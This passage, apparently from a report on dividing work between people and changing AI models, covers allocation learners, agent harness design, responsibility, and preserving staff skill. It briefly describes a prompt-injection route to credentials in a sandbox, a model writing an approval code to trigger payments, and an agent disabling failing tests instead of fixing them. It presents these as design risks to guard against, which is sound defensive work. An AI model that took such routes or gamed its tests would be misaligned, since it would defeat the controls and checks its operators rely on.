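An interview with a stakeholder scores 0.23 and writing standard code scores 0.76. Fixed rules then remove the modes that the organisation doesn't allow. These rules might reserve regulatory reviews for people or ban autonomous work on risky tasks. The learner chooses from the remaining modes, using a simple heuristic for the first three cycles of work. After each task, it receives a reward that combines quality, time, cost and the person's well-being, which it uses to improve later choices.

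The simplest learner that Pelechano and colleagues tested gives each mode the score

*Q* + *C*√(ln *N* / *n*)

and picks the highest. *Q* is the mode's average reward so far, *N* is the number of choices the learner has made, *n* is how often it has chosen this mode, and *C* sets how much it favours modes it has rarely tried.

After a model is replaced, the average is misleading because it includes the old model's results. Suppose autonomous work has earned an average reward of 0.9 over 400 tasks, but earns only 0.6 with the new model. Supervised work earns 0.8. Leaving aside the bonus for rarely tried modes, it would take another 200 autonomous tasks for the average for autonomous work to fall to 0.8 (360 + 120 = 480, divided by 600). An organisation that knows the release date can clear the record. After an unannounced update, it would need a learner that gradually discounts old results.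 HAAS includes one, but Pelechano and colleagues left it out of their comparison because their runs were too short for the discounting to matter.

All the researchers' main results come from simulations. Each run had one simulated person and one simulated AI working through eight cycles of four tasks. The researchers chose the constants for fatigue, trust and loss of skill to be plausible, but didn't measure them. Giving every task to the AI cost the least in all eight scenarios. This is weak evidence about real workplaces, because the simulated hourly rates were €50 for a person and €2 for the AI in software work, and €32 and €8 in manufacturing.

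Having no fixed rules was best in four of the eight scenarios, and strong rules were best in the other four. In the standard software scenario, the cost per feature rose from about €161 with no fixed rules to €244 with the strictest. In the standard manufacturing scenario, the second-strictest rules were cheapest, at about €139 a batch compared with €147 for no rules, and they also left the person less tired.

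When the researchers doubled the runs to sixteen cycles, moderate rules became cheaper than no rules in both standard scenarios. They suggest the learner needed time to work well within the rules. If each cycle is a two-week sprint, as is common in software development, sixteen cycles take more than seven months, and a provider may release another model in that time.

Pelechano and colleagues never tested replacing the AI, and their simulated AI keeps the same abilities throughout. In preliminary runs with two real models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strategies ranked as they had in the simulation and quality fell only slightly, but the researchers don't report switching models during a run.

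The formula for scoring tasks can go out of date too. Its weights draw heavily on 2023 studies of what AI did well, and it assumes that creative and ambiguous work suits people, which makes it a new Fitts list with numerical weights. Changing each weight by up to 30% didn't alter the ranking of the strategies, but a new model could reverse the advantage on some kinds of work. The learner can eventually correct a bad starting point, but somebody has to rewrite the fixed rules.

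### A stable rule with current measurements

An organisation that has to keep changing the allocation may not need a complicated learner to do it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* argues this using a mathematical model of an office with too few hours for checking.

Each case in the model goes through three stages, each with its own AI and specialist. A case succeeds only if the AI's output is right at all three. Four cases arrive in each period, but the office has enough staff time to check only one stage of one case. At first each AI is right 60% of the time, so only 21.6% of unchecked cases succeed (0.6³), and each specialist corrects 40% of the errors they see. Checking gives the specialist practice, and a successful correction has an 80% chance of improving the AI. Both the AI's accuracy and the specialist's correction rate can rise to 90%.

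The best place for the next check depends on which specialists and AIs have improved so far. Over 30 periods, the best adaptive policy produced the equivalent of 29.15 successful cases, after a deduction for checking and with less weight on later periods. The best schedule fixed in advance produced 26.62, and choosing a stage at random produced 26.30. When the AIs couldn't improve, adapting had almost no advantage over the best fixed schedule, so in this model its value comes largely from changes in what the AI can do.

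A simple rule closely matched the best policy. Under this rule, the office checks the stage with the least accurate AI and, if two are equal, chooses the one with the better specialist. It stops checking when every AI has reached its highest level, and makes the last check of the 30 periods only if the benefit justifies it. The rule kept 99.998% of the adaptive policy's advantage over the best fixed schedule, and 99.987% with five stages. These figures are exact calculations from invented assumptions, so they don't predict what a real office would gain. The near-perfect match also depends on a small model with known odds and only three levels of ability. The paper also describes a simulation of competing online platforms, in which a simple rule kept 81.5% of a learned policy's lead in market share.

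The rule on the card would hold up better than a fitted deferral rule when a new AI model is released, because it doesn't contain any AI's error rates. Somebody only has to look up which AI is currently the least accurate. The model of the office assumes that the office always has that information, and that AIs improve through checking and never get worse.

A silent update breaks both assumptions. Suppose all three AIs have reached 90% accuracy and the office has stopped checking. The provider then changes the AI at one stage, lowering its accuracy to 75%. The share of successful cases drops from 72.9% to 60.8%, but the office's records still list 90% for every stage, so under the rule on the card it still would not check. The office would have found the error by checking. An organisation that uses such a rule should therefore keep checking a small sample, even when checking has no benefit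 under the rule, and accept the extra work to keep its measurements current.

### Knowing who is doing what

A division that keeps changing can also confuse the people who work within it. Johnson explains that people work efficiently when they can predict what will happen around them and prepare for it. Moving functions between people and machines during the work changes what people have to watch and how they can respond. A captain and first officer, for example, expect to know which of them is flying the aircraft and which is monitoring. If the automation takes over a task and later hands it back, each pilot may assume someone else is doing it.

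Responsibility makes this worse because, as Johnson points out, people usually remain answerable for what the automation does, so they have to keep watching tasks they no longer perform. The automation also tends to add work when people are already busy, because it reaches its limits in unusual conditions. For example, when a model performs poorly on difficult claims, an adaptive system may hand twenty of them to an adjuster on the afternoon when she has the least time to read them.

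Supporters of adaptable allocation reply that the person should decide when the division changes, because people are less likely to be confused by a change they made themselves, and because somebody who has to answer for the outcome should be able to decide who does the work. Miller and Parasuraman's delegation interface, which they compare to a sports team's playbook, lets people assign work to automation much as they would to a human subordinate. The person calls a "play", such as searching an area, and can specify some of the details or leave them all to the automation. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, also treats who decides when to invoke automation as one of the main design choices.

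The reply deals with the confusion, but it makes the division depend on what the person believes about the machine. In Bansal and colleagues' defect-spotting game, workers chose whether to use the AI for each object, yet an update that made the AI more accurate but introduced new errors left them worse off. People's beliefs about a changed model can be as wrong as an outdated deferral rule, but a colleague can tell them about the change.

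Controlling the division of work also takes time. If an adjuster spent one minute deciding who should handle each of the 1,000 claims, the office would spend almost 17 hours a month just assigning them. At that volume the person has to choose a rule and let software apply it, as with a play, and keep the power to take back a kind of claim or a single case. A short rule such as the one on the card works well here, because the staff can predict where the next case will go and see which measurement was the reason. Confusion is then mostly limited to unusual days, when somebody overrides the rule and has to tell everyone else.

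## Building less around the model's current limits

A short rule that uses current measurements outlasts a complicated one fitted to a single model, and many people who build AI agents think simpler software around the model lasts longer too. An AI agent is a model that carries out a job over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers add instructions, checks and hand-offs to make up for the model's weaknesses. Each addition assumes that the model can't do something by itself. If the next release can, the addition wastes money or gets in the way. Developers who add less therefore have less to review after each release.

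The harness is part of function allocation because it assigns software or people work that the model might have done. For example, code that splits a job into steps does some of the planning, and a harness that sends every claim with a handwritten letter to an adjuster leaves the reading to a person.

### What a harness contains

In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani (2026) counts everything except the model as part of the harness. The harness includes the standing instructions for each job, the tools and their descriptions, and a place to keep files. It usually also has a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run code without endangering anything else. Other code sets the order of the steps, divides a job among several agents and shortens the record of the work when it gets too long. Hooks are scripts that run automatically at set points, for example to test a program after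 every edit or to block a command that would delete data.

Every model, however capable, needs some of these parts, such as somewhere to run code. The case for building less applies to the parts that exist only because a particular model did something badly.

### Context resets

The best-known example involves the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. During a job that lasts for hours, the window fills up with earlier messages and tool results. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) reports that at Anthropic, where he works, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as the window filled. Engineers nicknamed this "context anxiety".

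The usual way to handle a full context window is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and the same agent continues. With Sonnet 4.5 that wasn't enough, so the engineers added context resets. The harness cleared the window, started a new agent and gave it a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. This kept the model working, but it made the harness slower and more complicated, used more tokens, and depended on the file containing everything the new agent needed.

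Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped ending jobs early, so Rajasekaran removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with ordinary compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, by three other employees, goes slightly further and says that the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Sonnet 4.5, which had needed the resets, dates from late September 2025, and Rajasekaran's account is from March 2026, so the resets became useless in less than six months.

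Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had to rewrite its harness for Sonnet 4.5. One reason, according to Kellogg's summary in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), was that the model kept track of its own context length and summarised aggressively near the end. Cognition reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the new Devin was twice as fast and 12% better on the company's own tests. It also kept the old version available for users who preferred it. A model release can therefore require new scaffolding as well as make old scaffolding useless.

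Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports how compaction performed with different models on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Some of that rise may come from better searching rather than better summaries, but compaction clearly helped the later models more.

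### Removing one part at a time

Rajasekaran's harness had three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the software in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would, and failed the sprint if any score fell below a set threshold. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as finished.

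He first tried the harness with Opus 4.5, asking for a program for making retro video games. A single agent without the harness took 20 minutes and cost $9, but the characters in its game didn't respond to the controls. The full harness took six hours and cost $200, and its game was playable, with some minor flaws.

He then cut the harness back drastically to simplify it. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so he started removing one part at a time and looking at the effect of each. Opus 4.6 came out while he was doing this, which gave him more reason to think that some parts were unnecessary.

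| Part | Weakness it made up for | What Rajasekaran did |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model ended long jobs early | Removed them with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | The model lost its way on a large build | Removed them with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The model overlooked faults in its own work | Moved its checks from every sprint to the end of the build |
| Planner | The model built too little from a short request | Kept it |

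With the simpler harness, Opus 4.6 built a music production program in 3 hours and 50 minutes for $124.70. The generator worked for more than two hours at a stretch without sprints. Three rounds of building cost $113.85, three rounds of evaluation $10.39 and the planner $0.46. The run cost $75 less than the one with Opus 4.5, but the two runs produced different programs, so their costs aren't directly comparable. Rajasekaran also judged the quality himself and reports only one run of each setup.

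The evaluator still found serious faults, including a record button that recorded nothing. Rajasekaran concluded that the evaluator is worth paying for only when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. A developer who tests removing it only on easy tasks will therefore wrongly conclude that it is no longer needed for hard ones.

### Independent tests

Anthropic sells models, so it benefits if customers believe a newer model can replace their own engineering. Outside researchers have found some support for that belief, though not for every harness.

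*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares two specialised coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with METR's own general ones. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 seemed to do better than METR's harnesses, one of which is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again.

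In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran a larger comparison on past machine-learning competitions, giving each system the same model, hardware and 24 hours. Letting the model run code and handle files itself, instead of only replying in a chat, made by far the biggest difference. Nothing they added after that significantly improved the results. Three agents that could message each other won medals in 33.3% of one set of competitions, compared with 55.7% for a single agent.

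The minimal harness built by Brilliantov and colleagues runs one long session with a few tools. With GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, it won medals in 62.5% of competitions, while the best of four more elaborate harnesses won them in 47.1%. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses was slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. These results would fit the idea that scaffolding mainly helps weaker models. But the minimal harness cost about $12 per run in model time, compared with $2 for one rival, because a single long session keeps resending its history. Brilliantov and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have tuned their own harness better than its rivals.

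Published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, also suggest that harnesses help newer models less. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares a minimal harness with each vendor's own. The vendor's harness added 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This is weak evidence because the vendors reported their own scores, the last model comes from a different company, and higher scores leave less room for a harness to help.

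Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHARP*, turned removal testing into a procedure. They switched off each module of a harness in turn and measured task success and tokens used. Next, they removed modules in groups, starting with those that seemed to waste the most tokens and keeping any whose removal had significantly hurt results. They then ran the smaller harnesses on new tasks.

One of the harnesses, OpenHands, correctly answered 29.4% of a set of general research questions with all 27 modules, 35% with 24 of them removed, and 14.4% with all 27 removed. PaperQA2, a harness for answering questions from scientific papers, did best with all its modules. Gao and colleagues used one model throughout, so they showed that some modules were redundant but did not test whether a newer model had made them redundant. The 35% may also be partly luck, since it is the best result from several harness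 sizes they tried.

*Harness^2* (2026) describes a case where removing parts of a harness on principle would have hurt performance. Agents had improved the harness from experience, which raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on office, web and coding tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. The average fell to 79.3 without the improved instructions, 75.5 without the improved skills, and 77.1 without the improved scripts.

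Removing parts one at a time can also mislead when two of them do the same job. Suppose the insurer's harness has two checks that catch the same 10 errors in 200 claims. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both lets the 10 errors through. The office should remove one and rerun the regression set before removing the other.

### Stable interfaces

Developers can also make parts easier to replace, so that a wrong assumption takes less work to correct. Anthropic did this in Managed Agents, a service that runs long jobs for customers. At first the service kept everything in a single container, an isolated package of software, and if the container failed, the work was lost. Anthropic had also built the harness on the assumption that the files it needed were in the same container, which caused trouble when customers wanted Claude to work inside their own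 private networks.

Anthropic then separated the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session is a permanent log of everything that has happened. The harness is the loop that calls Claude and passes on its requests to use tools. The sandbox is where code runs. The harness sends a tool's name and an input and gets text back, regardless of what kind of machine did the work. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

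Anthropic compares this to an operating system, in which the same command reads a file from a 1970s disk or a modern drive. The log is especially useful when models change, because compaction discards details and nobody can be sure which ones a future model will need. With the full log stored outside the context window, developers can change how the harness summarises the work and still recover what an earlier summary left out.

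The separation also cut the median wait for a session's first output by about 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container to start. The shorter wait is a good reason to separate the parts, but it doesn't show that the interfaces will last. Anthropic still assumes that Claude will need to store information and run code. Those assumptions should last longer than the assumption that a model will end jobs early, because they depend on what the work requires rather than on a weakness in one model.

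The insurer could put claim decisions behind an interface that takes in a claim and returns a decision with reasons, whether a model or an adjuster made it. After Model 2 arrived, the office could give routine claims back to the staff by changing one routing rule, without rebuilding the payment system or the customer letters.

### Protections that assume the model can't do something

In the original version of Managed Agents, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials for other systems. An attacker using prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads, only had to get Claude to look at its own environment to obtain those credentials. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the usual restrictions.

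Anthropic put credentials where code in the sandbox can't reach them. For many tools, a separate program called a proxy fetches the credential from a secure store and makes the request on Claude's behalf. A more obvious protection is to give each credential narrow permissions, but Anthropic points out that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited credential, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

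A better model can weaken a protection. Suppose the insurer lets its model edit the notes on a claim but not make payments, and another program pays any claim whose notes contain an approval code. Model 1 never connects the code with payment. Model 3 might make that connection and write the code, either by mistake or because a customer's letter included an instruction to do so. The protection is therefore weaker from the day Model 3 arrives, even though nobody has changed a permission. Hiding the credential wouldn't help, because the model can still edit the notes through the proxy. The payment program has to require an approval that the model can't write.

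Developers can sort components by whether a better model makes them more or less necessary. A reset or a sprint becomes less necessary. A limit on payments becomes more necessary, because a more capable model can find more ways around a weak limit and may be doing more of the work. Developers should keep such controls out of ordinary removal tests. Those tests measure how well the agent does its job, which a payment limit never improves, so the limit will seem unnecessary until it stops a bad payment. Developers should instead test a control by having people try to get the new model past it.

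Keeping controls may reduce performance very little. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding harness, Qwen Code, with the same model. Changes to the harness's security components consistently did no harm to the quality of the work.

Anthropic recommends giving hard-to-reverse actions their own tools, so that the harness can recognise them and ask a user to confirm. An organisation may also want a person to approve these actions for accountability, however capable the model is. Claude Code has a mode in which a second Claude checks whether each command is safe. Anthropic advises using this mode only when users trust the general direction of the task. The mode saves users work, but its protection depends on a model's judgement, so it needs retesting whenever either model changes.

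### The ratchet

Osmani describes a practice he calls the ratchet, which seems to do the opposite. Whenever an agent makes a mistake, the developer changes the harness so that the agent can't repeat it. For example, if an agent disables a failing test instead of fixing the fault, Osmani adds a line to its instructions, a script that searches for disabled tests before accepting any change, and a check by a reviewing agent.

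One advantage of the ratchet is that a script enforces a rule every time, while an instruction depends on the model following it. Another is lower cost. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) describes a training method that turns lessons from earlier failures into ordinary code, which costs much less to run than asking a model to work out the same steps on every job. The model still handles the parts that need an understanding of the particular task.

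Rules also accumulate, though, because people add them after mistakes and nothing prompts anyone to remove them. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no significant improvement in the number of bugs fixed across the 35 releases of Qwen Code, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Releases made up largely of fixes tended to use more tokens without solving more tasks, while those with many new features tended to solve more. With only 50 tasks, the study could have missed a small improvement, but the result is a reason not to assume that each fix makes the whole harness better.

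A rule may also correct for a weakness that comes from the harness rather than the model. In *AutoLab* (2026), a test of long research and engineering jobs, models tended to submit their work too soon in a harness designed for small code edits, so the researchers added instructions to keep going. This early stopping looks much like Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, but it came at least partly from the harness. Developers should try a model in a second harness before they build something permanent around its supposed weakness.

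Osmani removes a rule from the instructions when a capable model has made it redundant, and he wants to be able to trace every line to a specific failure. Following Rajasekaran, he also thinks that better models still need scaffolding, but for harder tasks.

The ratchet suits facts that no model could know, such as an office's own file formats, and mistakes serious enough to block even if they become rare. Building less suits general abilities that providers are working to improve, such as planning or keeping track of a long job. If a planning step takes 60 hours to build and saves 10 hours a month, the developer needs six months to recover the time spent, and should probably wait if a better model is expected in four months.

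Saving the failed case that prompted each rule makes the rule easier to remove later. When a new model arrives, the developer can switch off the rule and rerun the case, provided the rule isn't one of the controls. One clean run is weak evidence that the model has improved. If the old model made the mistake in one job out of ten, an equally unreliable new model would pass a single run 90% of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring the probability that such a model passes them all below 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

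## Dividing work by responsibility rather than ability

With testing, pinning, retraining and removing scaffolding, the division of work still depends on the model's abilities, so a new release can upset it. Some researchers think an organisation should base as much of the division as it can on things a release doesn't change, such as who has to answer for a decision and which skills the staff need to keep.

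Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015) observe in *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* that most allocation methods rely primarily on comparing abilities. Usability BoK's online guide *Function Allocation* also has designers consider hazards, human values, ethical issues and whether people want to do the work. None of these depends directly on which model is in use.

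### Complements instead of competitors

In *Allocation of functions between man and machines in automated systems* (1963), Jordan objected to comparing people with machines. He proposed giving them complementary functions instead of having them compete for each one. When they compete on a single scale, a person keeps a function only until some machine scores higher. The person is also judged as a kind of machine. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, makes this complaint about the tradition Fitts began, which tried to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them.

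A new model release can make a human role redundant even if that role complements the current model. For example, a better model may catch the odd applications that the current one misses and a loan officer spots. But better predictions don't make her role redundant if it is to grant exceptions on the bank's behalf.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, dispute the assumption that a machine can take over a function without changing the rest of the job. (The title mocks lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".) They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A table of who does what can't capture these effects. They would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

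Suppose the loan officer used to read every applicant's payslips and sometimes noticed that an employer had begun paying late. Once a model reads the payslips, she receives a summary and has to decide whether to trust it. She has lost a source of information and gained a checking task, and a list that only moves "read payslips" from her column to the model's would miss both changes. Johnson makes the related point that taking a function away from someone may reduce their workload less than expected, because they may now have to collect information that the function used to produce as a by-product.

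The argument is convincing as a warning, but an insurer can't use the question Dekker and Woods prefer to work out who should decide its 200 unusual claims. The argument also applies to dividing work by responsibility, since a new model changes what the responsible person has to do.

### Five requirements

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, are more specific. They don't look for the best allocation, because they doubt that one allocation suits every kind of operation. They set out five requirements that any allocation should meet:

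- Each person or machine must be capable of each function it receives.
- Each must be capable of its whole set of functions together, under realistic conditions.
- The team must be able to carry out the division with a reasonable amount of coordination.
- The division must suit the way the work unfolds over time.
- Somebody must have chosen the division deliberately.

The first requirement still concerns ability, but it sets a floor rather than assigning work to whoever performs best. Suppose the insurer's office requires 90% accuracy on any kind of claim. Model 1 meets that on routine claims but not on unusual ones, while the staff and Model 2 meet it on both. When Model 2 arrives, the model and the staff swap ranks in accuracy on routine claims, but both are still above the floor, so nobody has to move any work. That stability results in 32 more wrong decisions a month. The outcome depends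 heavily on the choice of floor, since a floor of 95% would have stopped Model 2 from deciding routine claims.

The second requirement rules out the common shortcut of automating everything possible and leaving the rest to people. The remaining tasks may not make a sensible job, and they can come all at once, as when an airline crew has to reprogram the autopilot for a new route while answering the controller. Each new AI model release can change which tasks remain.

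Coordination and timing can fail even when the human and the automation are each good at their own part. Feigh and Pritchett describe a pilot who controls an aircraft's pitch while the automation controls the throttle. Pitch and speed affect each other, so each must keep correcting for the other's actions. Measuring the pilot's and the automation's abilities separately wouldn't reveal this problem, and designers may need a simulation or real operations to find it.

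The requirement for a deliberate choice is the one that model updates most plainly break, because they can change which cases reach people.

### Responsible for somebody else's actions

Feigh and Pritchett distinguish authority (carrying out a function) from responsibility (being held accountable for the outcome). Managers who divide work among people usually consider both, but designers who give work to automation often consider only authority. The person accountable for the outcome then has to keep monitoring the machine.

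If the person can't judge the machine's output, she has to take it on trust. With no sound basis for that trust, she may accept too much or too little of the output, and people will call it human error when the division of work caused the mistake. The researcher David Woods named this the "responsibility-authority double-bind" in 1985.

Johnson counted such mismatches in a simulation of an airliner's descent and approach, using four ways of dividing the work. The most automated division had three mismatched functions: following the planned descent, managing the route, and communicating with air traffic control. The next had two, the third had one, and the mostly manual division had none. More mismatches required more monitoring, which the simulated pilot dropped when his workload reached its limit. This danger is plausible, but the simulation can't show how often real crews drop monitoring,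 because Johnson programmed the pilot to put off low-priority actions when busy.

Handing functions back to the pilot removes mismatches but increases interruptions. In the two more manual divisions, the automation interrupted the pilot's checklists and briefings about once a flight, compared with about once every five flights in the more automated ones. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), a companion to Feigh and Pritchett's paper, therefore warns designers to examine such measures together because improving one may worsen another.

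Johnson's count treats the autopilot as responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed, assuming it is certified for those tasks. Feigh and Pritchett allow a similar exception for automation proven safe in all foreseeable conditions. A bank could hardly use that exception for a commercial AI model that the provider may soon replace.

### Refusing a loan

A hypothetical example shows how much of a division of work remains when the model improves. A bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and a loan officer must authorise every refusal.

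| Part of the work | Who does it now | Reason | After a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading payslips and bank statements | Officer | The model misreads scans | Moves to the model |
| Estimating the chance of default | Model | It predicts better than the officer | Stays with the model |
| Reassessing self-employed applicants | Officer | The model is weak on irregular income | Moves to the model |
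| Setting how much risk the bank accepts | Credit committee | The committee answers for the bank's losses | Stays with the committee |
| Authorising the refusal | Officer | She answers for it to the applicant and the bank | Stays with the officer |
| Hearing an appeal | A second officer | The applicant is owed a fresh look by somebody who can reverse the decision | Stays with the second officer |

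The bank assigns the work in the first three rows by ability. The better model changes two of those assignments, and a worse one could return the estimate of default to the officer. The bank assigns the last three by responsibility, so they stay the same with either model. It might later decide that officers need to authorise only refusals of large loans, but that would be a policy change for which a named person was responsible, not a result of a model release.

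The officer still authorises refusals, but what she needs to check can change with each release. With the old model, she compared its figures with the payslips, because it often misread them. The new model reads payslips correctly but might, for instance, treat a year of parental leave as unemployment. Her old check would not catch this, and she could take the matching figures as a reason to sign. The bank therefore still has to test each release to find out what she should look for, but it doesn't have to reconsider whether a person should be looking.

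### What people will be able to take back

The officer can judge a refusal only if she can still assess an application herself. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The usual approach leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, but someone who seldom runs the process gets little practice for handling them.

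*The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) proposes developmental function allocation, in which designers count the abilities people keep or gain as one result of dividing the work, alongside how well the person and the AI perform together today. Designers identify in advance the acts through which an important skill develops, leave people a real opportunity to perform them, and later test what those people can do without equivalent help.

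Most delegation is harmless by this standard. Trifonov and Levit don't object to delegating transcription or routine calculation when those aren't the skills at stake. Delegating a causal diagnosis, or the choice of which model to use, may remove practice a person needs. The bank could let the model read every payslip but have officers write their own reasons for some refusals before seeing the model's. Trifonov and Levit write mainly about education, and their position paper has no data of its own, so whether this would preserve a loan officer's judgement remains to be tested.

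Evidence that people lose skills they already had is thinner than talk of "deskilling" might suggest. The most direct field result comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and others, cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026). The study compared experienced endoscopists' unassisted examinations before and after AI assistance became routine. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a large drop of about a fifth. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients who came for unassisted examinations.

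The other studies that Singh and colleagues cite mostly concern people who were still learning. In a field experiment by Bastani and others, high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more mathematics problems while they had it, then scored below classmates who had never used it. According to Trifonov and Levit, a tutor with safeguards designed with teachers' help largely prevented this. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who used AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. These people failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one. Trainees who have never decided a claim alone may therefore be more at risk than adjusters with twenty years' experience, and employers may need to protect them first.

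### How much skill to keep in reserve

Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of how much an employer should invest in keeping people able to take over. It separates an AI's capability, which is how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, which is how often it works. Let *α* be the share of tasks the AI gets right when it works, *π* the probability that it fails and the worker has to do the task alone, and *s* the share the worker gets right unaided. The employer chooses the worker's engagement *h*, from 0 (the AI does everything it can) to 1 (the worker is fully involved). The share of tasks done correctly is then

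(1 − *π*)[*α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*)] + *πs*

where *δ* is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the AI's output. The model covers workers who are less accurate than the AI, so *s* − *α* is negative and engaging them lowers output today. In return, it changes their skill in the next period to

*s* + (1 − *π*)[*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*](*α* − *s*)

Here *φ* is the rate at which people learn and *γ* the rate at which unused skill fades. Skill holds steady when engagement *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*). In an illustration by Singh and colleagues, with *φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3, the engagement needed to keep a worker's skill from declining is 0.57 if the AI fails 45% of the time and 0.92 if it fails 5% of the time. People have fewer occasions to practise when the AI is more reliable, so the employer has to create more.

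A single employer has no reason to engage anyone in the second of the two periods. With *h* set to 0, output is (1 − *π*)*α* + *πs*, where *π* is the AI's failure rate, *α* is its capability when it works, and *s* is the worker's skill. If the AI fails on 10% of tasks, raising the worker's skill from 50% to 60% yields one more correct task per hundred, whether the AI's capability is 70% or 95%. If the AI fails on 2% of tasks, the gain is one per five hundred. A new release may therefore justify letting staff skills lapse if it fails less often, but not if it only scores higher when it works.

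An employer that wants workers only as a fallback engages its least-skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and cost less to bring up to a useful standard. This can reverse when workers can move between firms that pay the same wages. Workers then prefer the job that builds more valuable skill, so firms have a reason to invest in the better workers to attract them. If workers respond only weakly to the chance to build skill, firms engage them less than a single employer would, because workers take their skill with them when they leave.

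Separating capability from reliability is useful, but two of the model's assumptions limit what it implies for changing AI. The first is that the AI never gets worse between periods. An office that receives something like Model 2 may find that its staff's skill has become more valuable just after it let that skill decline. The second is that everyone can tell when the AI has failed. In the model, wrong answers that nobody notices count as part of the AI's capability, and a less accurate worker can't improve on them, though in practice such a worker might catch a particular kind of mistake.

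### Responsible in name only

Critics can object that responsibility is stable only in a formal sense. The officer remains responsible for the refusal through every release, but if she can no longer assess the model's reasoning, she is signing for something she doesn't understand. Trifonov and Levit accept that formal authority doesn't make anybody competent, and that noticing an error doesn't give a person permission to override it. The bank also can't simply ask her whether she still understands. Trifonov and Levit cite two studies by Fernandes and others, with 698 participants, in which people using AI reasoned more accurately on logical tasks but substantially overestimated their own performance.

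People often answer for work they couldn't do themselves. A hospital director, for example, is responsible for surgery without being a surgeon. But the director relies on surgeons who also have to answer for their work, whereas Feigh and Pritchett stress that automation has no sense of responsibility and doesn't worry about consequences. The example therefore gives only limited support for making people responsible for AI work they couldn't do themselves.

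A better reply is to give officers this responsibility only if testing shows that they can judge refusals. The bank could mix 20 refusals it knows are wrong into the officer's normal work over several months, and stop each one before it reaches an applicant. If she catches 18, her signature is a meaningful check. If she catches 4, she needs more time, better information or training. If no officer can do much better, the bank should stop pretending that officers control individual refusals. The executive who chose the model can still answer for its overall error rate, which an executive can judge, and the bank can decide whether that is enough for such decisions.

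### Paying for practice

The other objection is that keeping people on work a model does better costs money and produces worse decisions. With Model 3, leaving all 200 unusual claims to the staff means 4 fewer correct decisions and 100 more hours of staff work a month. The customers whose claims go to the less accurate side also never agreed to have them used for staff practice.

Supporters can reply that the staff don't need all 200 claims to stay in practice. Suppose the office gives them 40 a month. At the earlier costs of €1,000 for a wrong decision and €20 for half an hour's work, this costs €800 in extra errors (40 × 0.02 × €1,000) and €800 in time. Suppose also that 40 claims are enough to keep the staff at 95% accuracy, that without them their accuracy would fall to 85%, and that Model 3 becomes unusable for a week in which the staff have to decide 250 claims. Being in practice then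 prevents 25 errors and saves €25,000, enough to pay for almost 16 months of practice. The office should continue the practice if it expects such a week more often than once every 16 months. Otherwise it needs a cheaper way to keep the staff in practice or another reason to give them claims.

Employers can also reduce the harm to customers. Singh and colleagues mention rules that have workers commit to a judgement before they consult the AI, and report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. An adjuster could write down her decision on each of the 40 claims before seeing Model 3's. A senior colleague could then settle the disagreements, about three a month at most, before any customer received a letter.

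Deciding claims alone keeps the adjuster able to take over, but it may not keep her good at spotting Model 3's mistakes. Trifonov and Levit list error detection and recovery as separate abilities that need not improve or decline together. A new model can make the adjuster worse at catching errors without affecting how well she decides claims by herself, so an office that needs both abilities has to test both.

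## How much releases and silent updates change

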